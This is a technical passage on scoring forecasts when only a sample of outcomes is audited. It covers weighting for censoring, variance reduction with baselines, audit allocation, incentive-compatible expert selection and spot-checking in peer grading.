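where q is the true selection probability. Because the two errors multiply, small ones nearly vanish. If the outcome model is off by 0.10 and the weights are off by 10%, the best report is off by only 0.01.

Larger errors in both models can seriously distort the best report. The table uses the same two halves as before, with event rates of 0.8 and 0.2, and shows the best report for a forecaster who can't tell them apart and whose honest report is 0.50.

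| Assumed selection probabilities | Assumed event rates | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.02 (right) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.8 and 0.2 (right) | 0.50 |
| 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.90 |

A roughly correct outcome model removes most of the bias caused by bad weights. A model that ignores the difference between the halves doesn't help, and one that reverses the difference doubles the bias.

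The outcome model usually learns from the scored cases. It will be accurate for the unscored ones only if scoring is independent of the outcome given the features, and the weights need the same condition. If the outcome and selection models lack the same important feature, both can be wrong.

### Who fits the models

A forecaster paid by a weighted score can gain by influencing the weights. Suppose 5% of a doctor's forecasts get scored, and the hospital estimates that percentage partly from notes he writes. If his notes lower the estimate to 4%, his expected payment rises by a quarter. If the hospital charged him penalties instead, he would want a higher estimate. In both cases, the forecast that gives him the best expected payment stays the same as long as it doesn't affect the weights.

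Some methods use probabilities that depend on the distribution the forecaster is supposed to predict. Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, proposes scoring each censored patient partly as if the event had happened by a given time and partly as if it had not, weighted by the probability of each. He proves that this extension of the Brier score is proper if those probabilities are right. But if an organiser takes them from the forecast itself, the forecaster influences the weights used to score her.

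Suppose an event has a probability of 0.5, 60% of outcomes are missing at random, and the method treats every missing outcome as a non-event. A forecaster who honestly reports 0.5 expects a squared-error penalty of 0.25. If she reports 0, she gets no penalty on the missing outcomes and expects a penalty of 0.5 on the other 40%, or 0.20 overall, so she does better by lying. Scoring unaudited predictions as if the report were true had the same flaw.

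Jonkers and colleagues showed this in a simulation designed to expose it. Half of the events were due at about the same time, and 60% of people dropped out just before then. When the probabilities were taken from the forecast being scored, the true forecast had an average penalty of 0.0250, and a false forecast that put nearly all the events much later had a lower one, 0.0184. With the correct probabilities, the false forecast's penalty was 0.0422.

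Software can exploit the same weakness even when nobody intends to cheat. In *Inverse-Weighted Survival Games*, Han, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) trained one model to predict events and another to predict censoring, and each model supplied the weights for the other's score. They show that if a program minimizes the sum of the two scores, a pair of false models can get a lower total than the true pair, because each model can reduce the total by changing the other's weights. They avoid this by holding the weights fixed while adjusting the model being scored. Training then stays at the true pair if it gets there, but they prove only in a special case that it can't settle anywhere else.

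Doubly robust payments have a similar weakness if the organiser uses the forecaster's report as the outcome estimate m. This does no harm when the weights are right. But if the estimated selection probability is twice the true one, a forecaster who believes the probability of the outcome is 0.7 expects a payment of 0.79 for reporting 0.7 and 0.85 for reporting 1.

The organiser should therefore fit both models without using the forecasts, and use the same fitted models for every forecaster. Jonkers and colleagues recommend fitting the censoring model on a separate sample or by *cross-fitting*. In cross-fitting, the analyst divides the data into several parts, fits the model on all but one, uses it to weight the scores in the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Prince and colleagues compared fitting the censoring model on the forecasts' training data with fitting it on the test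 data. The choice usually made little difference, but they say the test data may be better when the sample is small or noisy, or when censoring depends on patients' features.

### When the missing outcome affects the selection

None of these models can correct for an outcome that affects its own chance of being recorded in ways the features don't capture. A government might stop publishing a statistic because the latest figure is bad, and a forecasting site would then annul its question about that figure. Jonkers and colleagues raise the same concern about their own forecasts of kidney injury in intensive care, where follow-up ends when a patient leaves the unit or dies. Sicker patients may leave at different times from healthier ones with identical records. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) notes that such dependence can bias Kaplan-Meier weights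 even in very large samples.

In the earlier example, a doctor forecast a 30% chance that an infection would come back. This time, the clinic doesn't know how often patients return after a recurrence or a recovery. Out of 1,000 patients, 270 return with a recurrence, 210 return recovered, and the clinic never hears from the other 520. Any number of those 520 could have had a recurrence, so the recurrence rate could be anywhere from 27% to 79%. More patients with the same return rates would not narrow the range.

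The doctor's score is just as uncertain. His report of 0.30 earns a Brier reward of 0.51 after a recurrence and 0.91 after a recovery. The 480 known outcomes contribute 328.8 points. The 520 missing outcomes would add between 265.2 and 473.2 points, so his average over all 1,000 patients lies between 0.59 and 0.80. A colleague who reported 0.56 for everyone would score higher on the known outcomes. Over all the patients, his average could be anywhere from 0.19 below hers to 0.08 above it, so the clinic can't tell who is the better forecaster.

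The clinic also cannot safely pay forecasters the lowest score consistent with the data. The worst case is that every missing patient had a recurrence if the doctor reports a probability below one half, and that they all recovered if he reports one above it. He would then do best to report exactly 0.50, which limits his loss in either case.

Outside knowledge can narrow the range. If the clinic is sure that patients with a recurrence are at least as likely to return as patients without one, the recurrence rate is at most 56%, the rate among those who returned. If it is also sure that patients with a recurrence are at most three times as likely to return, the rate is at least 30%. This range is only as reliable as the two assumptions, and the clinic can't test them from its records.

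A small random audit replaces the assumptions with data. The clinic could telephone 52 of the 520 missing patients, chosen at random, and give each of their scores a weight of 10. If the true recurrence rate among all 1,000 patients is 30%, the clinic should find about three recurrences and 49 recoveries, which represent 30 and 490 patients. Adding the patients who returned gives 300 recurrences in total, so the doctor's best report is again 0.30. The clinic doesn't need to know why patients return, but the patients it calls have to answer. If it can't reach five of the 52, those five represent 50 patients. Their missing outcomes make the recurrence rate uncertain by five percentage points, compared with 52 before the calls.

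## The variance cost and how to spend a fixed number of audits

When a clinic telephones 52 of 520 missing patients and counts each one as ten, its estimate is right on average, but three or four unusual patients among the 52 can make it badly wrong. Weighting audited predictions likewise removes bias but adds noise. The amount of noise depends on how many predictions the auditor checks, which ones she checks, and how well she can guess their scores beforehand.

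### How much noise the weights add

The examples below mostly use a penalty S on each prediction, where lower is better. S is the squared error (y - r)^2, or one minus the Brier reward. The auditor checks each of N predictions independently with probability q and averages A × S/q over all N.

Each weighted score has the right mean. Its square is S^2/q^2 with probability q and zero otherwise, which averages to E[S^2]/q, where E means the average over predictions. Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance of one weighted score, and dividing by N gives the variance of the average:

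(E[S^2]/q - mean^2) / N.

Suppose penalties have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the auditor checks 5% of 10,000 predictions. Then E[S^2] is 0.20^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.1025, and the variance of the estimate is (0.1025/0.05 - 0.20^2)/10,000 = 0.000201. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.0142, so the estimate will usually be within about 0.03 of the true mean.

The plain average of the 500 or so audited penalties has a standard error of only 0.25/√500, or 0.0112. The weighted average is noisier because the number of audits varies. The auditor expects 500 but could easily get 480 or 520, and the weighted total rises and falls with that number even if every penalty is typical. She can avoid this by drawing exactly 500 predictions, which makes the two averages equal.

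The standard error also depends on whether she weights penalties or rewards. The rewards in this example have a mean of 0.80 and the same standard deviation as the penalties, but their weighted average has a standard error of 0.0366, because variation in the number of audits adds more error when the scores are large.

### Telling two forecasters apart

Suppose the mean penalties of two forecasters differ by 0.02. If both forecast the same questions, each audit scores them both, and the auditor can average the differences. If those differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the number of audits she needs is

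[(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15/0.02]^2,

or about 440. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At an audit rate of 5%, the forecasters would have to answer about 8,800 questions. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take four times as many.

If the forecasters answered different questions, the auditor would need about 2,450 audits per forecaster, given a standard deviation of 0.25. Sharing questions helps because a question that surprises one forecaster usually surprises the other too, and the surprise cancels in the difference between their scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares the two designs for ranking machine-translation systems. It shows that either design can be better in theory, depending on how the scores vary together, but scoring both systems on the same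 sentences was generally better on the paper's data.

### Correcting a baseline

An auditor can often guess a prediction's score before checking it. An automatic grader might have rated the answer, or similar questions might have produced similar penalties in the past. Call this cheap estimate the baseline, b. She can use the baseline for every prediction and then correct it with the audits:

b + A × (S - b)/q.

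This is the doubly robust payment from the previous section, with a selection probability q that the auditor knows. The correction averages q × (S - b)/q = S - b, so adding it to the baseline b gives an average of S, however bad the baseline is.

Since the average is S for each outcome separately, the forecaster expects the same reward as under full scoring, so she still does best by reporting honestly. The baseline can even depend on her report, as long as it doesn't depend on whether the prediction is audited. Earlier, paying unaudited forecasters 1 - r(1 - r), the Brier reward an honest forecaster would expect, encouraged them to claim certainty, but the same amount does no harm as a baseline. At an audit rate of 5%, a forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports 1 receives 1 unless an audit finds that the event didn't happen, in which case she receives 1 - 20 = -19. She expects 0.70, compared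 with 0.79 for an honest report.

The organiser must be able to collect the 19. If he rounds negative payments up to zero, the forecaster who claims certainty expects 0.985, as under the original flawed scheme, while the honest one expects about 0.86. The organiser could, for example, deduct losses from a balance that forecasters have already built up.

With a baseline, the variance of the average becomes

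(Var(S) + (1/q - 1) × E[(S - b)^2]) / N.

The first term is the variance that would remain if the auditor checked everything. The second depends only on the baseline's errors. Suppose the baseline has a correlation of 0.9 with the penalty, and the auditor has shifted and scaled it to fit past penalties as closely as possible. Its errors then have a standard deviation of 0.25 × √(1 - 0.81), or 0.109, and the standard error falls to about 0.0054.

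| Estimate of the mean score, N = 10,000 | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Weighted rewards, q = 5% | 0.0366 |
| Weighted penalties, q = 5% | 0.0142 |
| Plain average of 500 audited penalties | 0.0112 |
| Weighted penalties with the recentred baseline, q = 5% | 0.0054 |
| Every prediction scored | 0.0025 |

A plain average without the baseline would need about 2,170 audits to be as precise. Recentring matters when the number of audits varies. If the same baseline were too high by 0.3 throughout, the estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would be 0.0141, about the same as with no baseline.

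### What baselines save in model evaluation

Statisticians have used this correction for missing data since the 1990s. It became popular for machine learning in 2023 under the name *prediction-powered inference*, in which a model predicts every label and a small random sample of true labels corrects the predictions. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) extend it to samples that favour the cases where the model is least certain. Their formula for the mean is the corrected score above, with the model's prediction as the baseline. When every case has the same selection probability, the formula becomes prediction-powered inference. In experiments with survey, census and protein data, they report saving over 80% of the labels that a method without predictions would need.

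According to Gao and colleagues, when unaudited items greatly outnumber audited ones, the share of audits that a baseline saves is about the square of its correlation with the true score. For a comparison between two systems, the relevant correlation is between the baseline's difference for the two systems and the difference in their true scores. A correlation of 0.9 saves about 81% of the audits. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%, which would cut the 440 audits in the earlier example to about 280.

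The rule assumes that the auditor multiplies the baseline by the best constant, λ, which she can estimate from the audited items. A useless baseline gets a λ near zero and does little harm. A baseline that tends to be high when the true score is low gets a negative λ and is as useful as one with an equally strong positive correlation. The score estimate is exactly unbiased only if λ is fixed in advance, so an organiser who pays forecasters should estimate λ from earlier questions or from other people's scores.

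Gao and colleagues average the squared correlation over all pairs of systems and use it to rank automatic translation metrics by how much human work each would save. They tested the method on six datasets from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition. When they repeatedly drew small samples of human ratings, the metrics that ranked higher did save more.

Because the savings depend on the square of the correlation, a mediocre judge saves few human votes. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge about 55,000 pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared on the website LMArena. The model agreed with the human preference 68% of the time. If there were no ties and each side won half of the comparisons, that agreement would mean a correlation of 0.37 and save only about 13% of the human votes.

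The baseline may also cost something. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best audit rate when a cheap rater grades every answer, an expensive rater grades a random share, and the budget covers both. If the cheap rating costs a fraction k of the expensive one, the best rate is

q = √(k × E[(S - b)^2] / (Var(S) - E[(S - b)^2])).

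With the numbers from the earlier example and a cheap rating that costs 1% of an audit, the best audit rate is 4.8%. The cheap rater is worth using only if its mean squared error is below 1/(1 + k) of the variance of the true scores. Otherwise, the auditor should spend the whole budget on audits.

They tested the method by estimating how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in a set of chatbot comparisons. To reach a typical error of 0.05, it needed about 40% of the budget that expensive ratings alone would have required, and about 50% when the set was limited to the comparisons that were easiest and hardest for the cheap rater. In both cases, the expensive rater was a panel of ten judgments by a Gemini model, and the cheap one was a small model trained on other comparisons to predict them, so the savings don't show how well an automatic judge can replace human raters. On a question-answering dataset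 with human labels, where the auditor had to check 200 answers to set the rates, the method still improved on expensive ratings alone, but by less.

Most of this work assumes the auditor fixes the selection rule in advance. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends this work to leaderboards that use the votes so far to choose which two models to compare next. Such a leaderboard can give more comparisons to models that are hard to separate without biasing the ranking.

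### Shortcuts that reward misreporting

Large weights make averages noisy, and analysts commonly reduce the noise in two ways. Both are usually reasonable when nobody is gaming the result, but they can undo the incentive to report honestly when the audit probability depends on the report.

One is clipping, which caps the weight at some maximum. If every prediction has the same selection probability, the cap multiplies every score by the same constant, so honest reporting is still the best strategy. But suppose an auditor checks half of all reports of 0.9 or more and 5% of the rest, as in an earlier example. The correct weights are 2 and 20. If he caps them at 10, reports of 0.9 or more still count in full, while all other reports count half.

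| Payment | Belief | Report | Correct weights | Weights capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | 0.70 | 0.70 (honest) | 0.79 | 0.395 |
| Brier reward | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Squared-error penalty | 0.95 | 0.95 (honest) | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Squared-error penalty | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.051 | 0.026 |

Capping the weights gives a forecaster scored with rewards an incentive to exaggerate her confidence, and one scored with penalties an incentive to understate it. A better way to keep the weights small is to raise the lowest selection probability. If the auditor gave each of the less confident reports at least a 10% chance of being checked, no weight would exceed 10, so none would need capping.

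The other habit is dividing the weighted total by the sum of the audited predictions' weights instead of by N. If all predictions have the same selection probability, this is harmless and gives the plain average, with its lower standard error. But if reports affect the selection probabilities, the forecaster can influence the divisor. In the extreme case of a single prediction, the weight appears in both the total and the divisor and cancels out, so she receives the unweighted score whenever she is audited. Under the rule q = r, a forecaster who believes 0.3 then does best to report 0.72 again. The distortion is roughly inversely proportional to the number of audits, because each report has less effect on a larger sum.

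Normalising can also distort reports when it turns scores into shares of influence. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) studies methods that give each of several experts a weight and consult one of them with a probability equal to her share of the total. A standard method multiplies each expert's weight by one minus a constant times her penalty, then divides by the sum of all the weights. Suppose there are three experts and the constant is 0.5. Two of them report 0, and the third believes the probability is 0.5. If the event happens, the other two lose weight, so the sum falls and each unit of weight the third expert keeps becomes a larger share of the total. Her score therefore affects her share more when the event happens, and she does best to report about 0.53.

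### Where to spend the audits

So far the auditor has checked every kind of prediction at the same rate. She can do better by checking the predictions whose scores she is least able to guess. Suppose prediction i has a typical baseline error σ, measured as the square root of E[(S - b)^2] for predictions like it, and an audit of it costs c. The part of the variance that depends on the audit rates is the sum of σ^2/q over all predictions, and the budget limits the sum of c × q. Raising one rate and lowering another stops helping when σ^2/q^2, the reduction in variance from a slightly higher rate, is the same multiple of c everywhere. The best rates are therefore proportional to

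σ / √c,

with a limit of 1 on any rate.

Suppose there are 900 easy items with a baseline error of 0.1, 100 hard ones with a baseline error of 0.4, and enough money for 130 equally priced audits. The rule gives audit rates of 10% for the easy items and 40% for the hard ones. The table shows the standard error due to the audits, which is the typical gap between the estimate and the average from checking all 1,000 items.

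| Plan | Audits of easy items | Audits of hard items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 13% of each | 117 | 13 | 0.0129 |
| In proportion to baseline error | 90 | 40 | 0.0102 |
| Halfway between the two | 103.5 | 26.5 | 0.0107 |

An auditor using the same rate for both groups would need about 192 audits to match the second plan. If the hard items cost four times as much to check, the same budget would pay for about 69 easy audits and 15 hard ones.

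The auditor has to estimate σ, and a bad estimate can greatly increase the variance. Suppose she is so sure of one item that she gives it a selection probability of 0.1%, but the baseline is off by 0.5. That item alone adds 0.25 × 999, or about 250, to the sum of squared errors, which was 105 for all 1,000 items in the second plan. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor measures of uncertainty can make this kind of sampling too noisy.

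Zrnic and Candès guard against such errors by mixing the targeted rates with a uniform one. The third plan in the table mixes them in equal shares, which gives every item a selection probability of at least 6.5%. With this floor, the misjudged item would add less than 4 to the sum, and the standard error rises only from 0.0102 to 0.0107 when the estimates are right. A floor also guarantees positivity. An auditor may need a higher floor to ensure that forecasters put effort into the easy items.

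Targeting helps only if the baseline's errors vary a lot between items and the auditor can tell where they are large. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that targeted rates did only slightly better than a single well-chosen rate on most of their data, but clearly better on the set they built from the easiest and hardest comparisons. When they gave the method the cheap rater's actual errors, it often did much better, so the weak point was the estimate of uncertainty. They recommend the single rate as a simple method that still helps when targeting is difficult.

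Which predictions deserve an audit also depends on what the auditor wants to measure. To estimate how often an event happens, Zrnic and Candès look hardest at cases to which a model gives a probability near 0.5, because those outcomes are the hardest to guess. To estimate a Brier score, an auditor should almost ignore reports of 0.5, since they earn 0.75 whether or not the event happens. The two possible scores for a report of r differ by 2r - 1. If the forecaster is honest and the baseline is her expected score, the baseline's typical error is

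|2r - 1| × √(r(1 - r)).

This formula gives zero for a report of 0.5 and its maximum, 0.25, for reports near 0.15 and 0.85. An auditor can use it to set her audit rates, with a minimum rate in case the forecaster is overconfident. Because her rates then depend on the reports, she has to use the full inverse-probability weights, without clipping or normalising them.

### Larger stakes and cautious forecasters

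Baselines and better-chosen audits reduce the noise in the auditor's estimate, but a forecaster paid by weighted scores still faces rare, large payments. This makes no difference to a forecaster who cares only about her average payment. A risk-averse forecaster already moves her report towards one half when every prediction is scored, and the weights make her move it further.

Suppose her utility from a payment of x is -exp(-0.1x), a standard form in which her caution doesn't depend on how much she already has. For small amounts, she is nearly neutral: an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth about 0.49 to her. An even chance of 0 or 20 is worth only 5.7. If her audited Brier reward is multiplied by m, setting the derivative of her expected utility to zero gives

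ln(r/(1 - r)) = ln(p/(1 - p)) - 0.1 × m × (2r - 1).

The last term pulls the report towards one half, and it grows with m. For a forecaster who believes 0.7, the best reports are:

| Audit rate | Multiplier m | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.66 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.605 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.535 |

A baseline doesn't help her, because her two possible payments after an audit still differ by (2r - 1)/q whatever b is. If the audit rate is 5% and the organiser divides all payments by 20, the best report returns to 0.69, but he loses the stronger deterrent against exaggeration that the weights provided.

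If every prediction has the same selection probability, the organiser can pay the plain score for audited predictions and use weights only in his own estimates. If selection depends on the reports or on information the forecaster lacks, he needs weights in the payments too, but he can pay in chances of winning a prize, as in the coin-flip experiments. For example, if no prediction has a selection probability below 5%, an audited forecaster could receive a 0.05 × S/q chance of winning, where S is her Brier reward and q is the prediction's selection probability. This chance never exceeds 1, and its average is proportional to the full score.

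### Consulting one expert per round

Variance is also a problem for an organiser who repeatedly chooses whom to ask. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta, 2024) describes an agency that needs a forecast of a new event in every round. It pays one forecaster a fixed fee, for example $1,000, to research the event and report a probability. The others do no research, so the agency never learns what they would have reported. Each forecaster wants to be hired again and reports whatever makes that most likely. The agency wants the forecaster's honest belief and also wants to find out which forecaster is best.

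The usual measure of success is *regret*, the total penalty on the forecasts the agency used minus the total penalty on the best single forecaster's forecasts. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average loss per round from not knowing the best forecaster at the start shrinks towards zero.

When the agency can see everyone's reports, Freeman and colleagues solve the incentive problem by subtracting instead of dividing. They multiply each expert's share by

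1 - η × (her penalty - the average penalty weighted by shares),

where η is a small learning rate. The shares still add up to one, so there is no need to normalise them. An expert's new share falls in a straight line as her penalty rises, so under a strictly proper rule she maximizes its expected value by being honest. With K experts, regret is at most 2√(T ln K).

When the agency sees only one report per round, an algorithm called WSU-UX uses inverse-probability weights. The agency mixes the shares with a uniform distribution, which gets weight γ, so that each of the K experts has a selection probability of at least γ/K. It divides the chosen expert's penalty by her selection probability, counts everyone else's penalty as zero, and updates the shares as before. The estimated penalties are right on average and the experts can't affect the uniform part, so honesty remains optimal.

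The guarantee is much weaker because regret can now grow in proportion to T^(2/3) instead of √T. With ten experts and a million rounds, the bound is about 143,000, or 0.14 per round, compared with 0.003 per round when the agency sees every report. To halve the bound per round, the agency needs eight times as many rounds, instead of four times as many.

The weights cause the difference. The average square of an estimated penalty is the true penalty squared divided by the selection probability, which can be as low as γ/K. A larger γ reduces this noise but makes the agency consult poor forecasters more often.

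In practice, the algorithm did better than its guarantee. Freeman and colleagues ran it on forecasts from a FiveThirtyEight contest, using forecasters who had predicted all 267 American football games in the season. Its regret was only slightly higher than that of EXP3, a standard algorithm that doesn't guarantee honesty. But the forecasts had already been made, so the experiment could not test whether forecasters would have tried to manipulate EXP3.

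Mortazavi and colleagues proved that the worst case can occur. For every permitted choice of η and γ, some sequence of penalties produces regret of order T^(2/3). In their example, one of two experts has the maximum penalty in every round for the first 1% of the rounds and a perfect score from then on, while the other does the reverse. The first expert is far better overall, but her share becomes tiny during the bad start. When the agency does occasionally consult her in that period, it divides her penalty by a very small probability, and her share drops sharply. If the learning rate is very low, the algorithm takes too long to find the better expert, and if γ is high, it keeps consulting the worse one. Between these extremes, the noise causes the regret.

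That result applies only to WSU-UX. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) shows that a small change brings the regret down to order √(KT ln K). Before weighting a penalty, the agency multiplies it by 1 - η/q, where q is the expert's selection probability. This understates the penalties of rarely consulted experts, which offsets the damage from their noisy estimates. Since q is fixed before the expert reports, the change doesn't affect her incentives, unlike clipping a weight that depends on the report.

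They also propose a method called LB-Prod that uses no inverse-probability weights at all. It takes the chosen expert's penalty S as it is and counts everyone else's as zero. To keep the shares adding up to one, it then credits each expert i with

(share of i) × (share of the chosen expert) × S / (sum of all squared shares).

An expert who is rarely consulted is rarely penalised, but her credit is also small because it is proportional to her share. On average, the penalty minus the credit equals her share times the gap between her penalty when consulted and a level common to all the experts. Her share therefore tends to rise if her penalty when consulted is below that level and fall if it is above, so no weight is needed to correct for how rarely the agency consults her.

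Suppose two experts have shares of 90% and 10%, the learning rate is 0.01, and the agency consults the second, who gets a penalty of 0.5. WSU-UX, with γ at 0.04, cuts her share by 3.9%, while LB-Prod cuts it by 0.5%. The regret of LB-Prod is of order √(KT ln T), close to the best possible even when all the experts are honest. Even without weights, experts have an incentive to report honestly, as they do under purely random audits, because the agency chooses the expert before she reports and her future share is a linear function of her penalty.

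Zimmert and Marinov assume that each expert cares only about being chosen in the next round. A forecaster who hopes for years of work might accept a worse chance in the next round for better chances later. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, give the first methods that keep such forecasters exactly honest while regret per round shrinks to zero. When the agency sees every report, their method picks one expert at random for each past round and gives her a penalty point with a probability that rises linearly with her penalty, from 50% to 75%. The agency then uses the expert with the fewest points. Honesty in every round minimizes an expert's expected points, whichever future round she cares about.

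When the agency consults only one expert per round, Komiyama and colleagues' version sets aside some rounds for exploration. Its regret is again of order T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. They suspect that no exactly truthful method can do better with forecasters who look ahead, but they have not proved it.

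## How high the audit rate must be

When audits are purely random, honest reporting is optimal at any audit rate above zero. That result assumes the forecaster cares only about her score and already knows what she believes. In practice, she may benefit from a different report, or she may have to work to form a belief worth reporting. At a low audit rate, the expected penalty for a misreport, q × (r - p)^2, may be too small to outweigh that benefit or make the work worthwhile.

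### Outside stakes

Suppose the organiser multiplies the Brier reward by a scale k, and the forecaster also gains b for each unit by which her report rises. A consultant, for example, might win more business by sounding optimistic. Leaving out terms that she can't affect, she expects

b × r - k × q × (r - p)^2.

This is highest at

r = p + b/(2kq),

so she inflates every report by b/(2kq), up to a maximum report of 1. If b = 0.01 and k = 1, the inflation is:

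| Audit rate | Inflation of the report |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 |
| 20% | 0.025 |
| 5% | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.50 |

No audit rate removes the inflation entirely. The penalty grows with the square of the misreport, while the gain from the outside stake grows in proportion to it, so a very small exaggeration brings almost no penalty but still earns its full share of the gain. The organiser must therefore decide how much inflation to tolerate. Keeping it to 0.02 in this example requires an audit rate of at least 25%. If he knew b, he could cancel the stake by charging the forecaster b × r, but people rarely disclose such interests.

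Sometimes the forecaster gains only if her forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose a project goes ahead only if the forecast is at least 60%, and she gains 0.01 if it does. She then exaggerates if her belief falls short of 60% by less than √(0.01/(kq)), and otherwise reports honestly. With k = 1, this margin is 10 percentage points under full scoring and about 45 at an audit rate of 5%.

A forecaster who can influence the outcome has a different kind of incentive to misreport, because she can make the event easier to predict. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds a penalty for misreporting to a proper score. He assumes that investigators can sometimes discover what the forecaster really believed, for instance by demanding her documents. An audit of the outcome alone would not reveal this. In one of his models, the probability of the event moves part of the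 way from p towards the report r. If it moves halfway and there is no penalty, a forecaster who starts from p = 0.7 does best to report 1. An expected penalty of (r - p)^2 lowers her best report to 0.8, and a penalty five times as large lowers it to 0.72.

Chan proves that no penalty of this kind makes her fully honest under a strictly proper score, unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1. He proposes replacing the score with a flat fee, so that only the penalty depends on her report. Any positive penalty is then enough to make her honest. He suggests that this might suit a salaried expert, but says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

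### Paying for research

A forecaster with no outside stake may still not bother to find anything out. Suppose she starts at 50%, and some research would move her to either 80% or 20%. Her expected squared error would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, so with k = 1 the research raises her expected payment by 0.09 × q. If it costs her 0.003 in time and trouble, she will do it only if

q ≥ 0.003/0.09 = 3.3%.

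At a lower rate, she skips the research and reports 50%. This report is honest, and about half of the events she gives 50% will happen, so she would pass a calibration check.

Further research is worthwhile only at a higher audit rate, because each new source usually adds less. If a second source were independent, equally accurate and equally expensive, it would reduce her expected squared error only from 0.16 to about 0.118, so she would consult it only if the audit rate were at least 7.1%. Someone who is already 95% sure has an expected squared error of only 0.0475, so even research that settled the question completely would need an audit rate of at least 6.3% to be worth 0.003.

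The organiser can also choose a scoring rule that rewards research more. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2020) considers an expert who must predict tomorrow's flip of a biased coin and can practise today at a fixed cost per flip. Every proper rule gives her a reason to report her estimate truthfully, but some give her more reason than others to keep flipping. The paper defines an index that compares rules by how strongly they encourage her to keep flipping.

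In the earlier example, suppose half of the payment is the Brier reward and the other half is a prize of 1 for putting the probability on the correct side of 50%. The combined payment is still strictly proper and runs from 0 to 1. Research now raises the forecaster's expected audited payment by 0.195 instead of 0.09, because it improves her chance of choosing the right side from 50% to 80%. The minimum audit rate falls to about 1.5%. But the prize adds no incentive for research that could only move her probability from 90% to 80% or 100%, since she would stay on the same side.

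### Larger payments instead of more audits

These thresholds depend on the audit rate and the scale k only through their product, so an organiser can offset fewer audits with larger payments, as inverse-probability weighting does.

The organiser can replace audits with larger payments only until he reaches the largest payment or penalty he can impose. If k can't exceed 5, keeping inflation to 0.02 in the first example requires an audit rate of at least 5%, however cheap the payments are compared with the audits. If k can't exceed 1, it requires at least 25%. Larger payments also lead cautious forecasters to report probabilities closer to 50%, so the largest useful payment may be smaller than the organiser's budget allows.

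### Spot checks in peer grading

In peer grading, an instructor can offer students only a small part of their course grade for marking each other's work. Teaching assistants can regrade a few assignments and reward students who gave the same grade. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) works out how often the assistants must do this.

Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019), in *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, give the answer for two possible grades, good (a) and bad (b), where careful graders choose b less often. If every report has the same chance of a check, the minimum audit rate is

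x* = (c/R)/(P_bb - P_ab).

Here c is the effort a student spends reading an assignment carefully, and R is her reward for matching the assistant. P_bb is the chance that two careful graders would both call an assignment bad. P_ab is the chance that one particular grader would call it good and the other bad.

Suppose 40% of assignments are bad and careful graders, including the assistant, are right 90% of the time. The probability that two careful graders both say "bad" is 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33. The probability that the first says "good" and the second says "bad" is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whatever the quality of the assignment. The difference is 0.24, so if the effort of reading is equivalent to 6% of the reward, the minimum audit rate is 0.06/0.24, or 25%.

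The 0.24 is what a student gains from reading when an assistant checks her, because a careful student matches the assistant 82% of the time and one who writes "good" without reading matches 58% of the time. If the effort of reading were worth more than 24% of the reward, students would skip it even if the assistants checked everything. The assistants' mistakes raise the minimum rate. If the assistants were always right, a careful student would match them 90% of the time and one who didn't read would match them 60% of the time, so the minimum rate would fall to 20%.

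### Checking bad grades more often

A lazy student in this example always writes "good", because most assignments are good. Zarkoob and colleagues remove this advantage by checking "bad" reports more often. Students can earn the reward only if they are checked, so those who report "bad" get more chances to earn it.

With the same numbers, the best rates are 16.4% for "good" reports and 22.7% for "bad" ones. A student then expects 9.5% of R if she always writes the same grade without reading, whichever grade she picks, and the same amount, after the cost of reading, if she reads and reports honestly. Any slightly higher pair of rates in the same proportion makes careful grading strictly better. Earlier, a rate that depended on the report gave honest forecasters a reason to lie, but here the designers chose the rates so that this effect cancels the advantage of guessing the common grade.

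If three students grade each assignment, an assistant must check about 20% of assignments instead of 25%. The saving can be larger when bad assignments are rarer. In one of Zarkoob and colleagues' examples, 80% of assignments are good, graders are right 90% of the time and reading takes effort worth 4% of the reward. The assistants' workload falls from 50% of assignments under a fixed rate to 18% when three students grade each one. With ten students, the workload is just under half of the fixed-rate workload, because somebody is more likely to report "bad". If reading took effort worth 10% of the reward, no fixed rate would persuade students to read, but checking about 72% of "bad" reports and a smaller share of "good" ones would.

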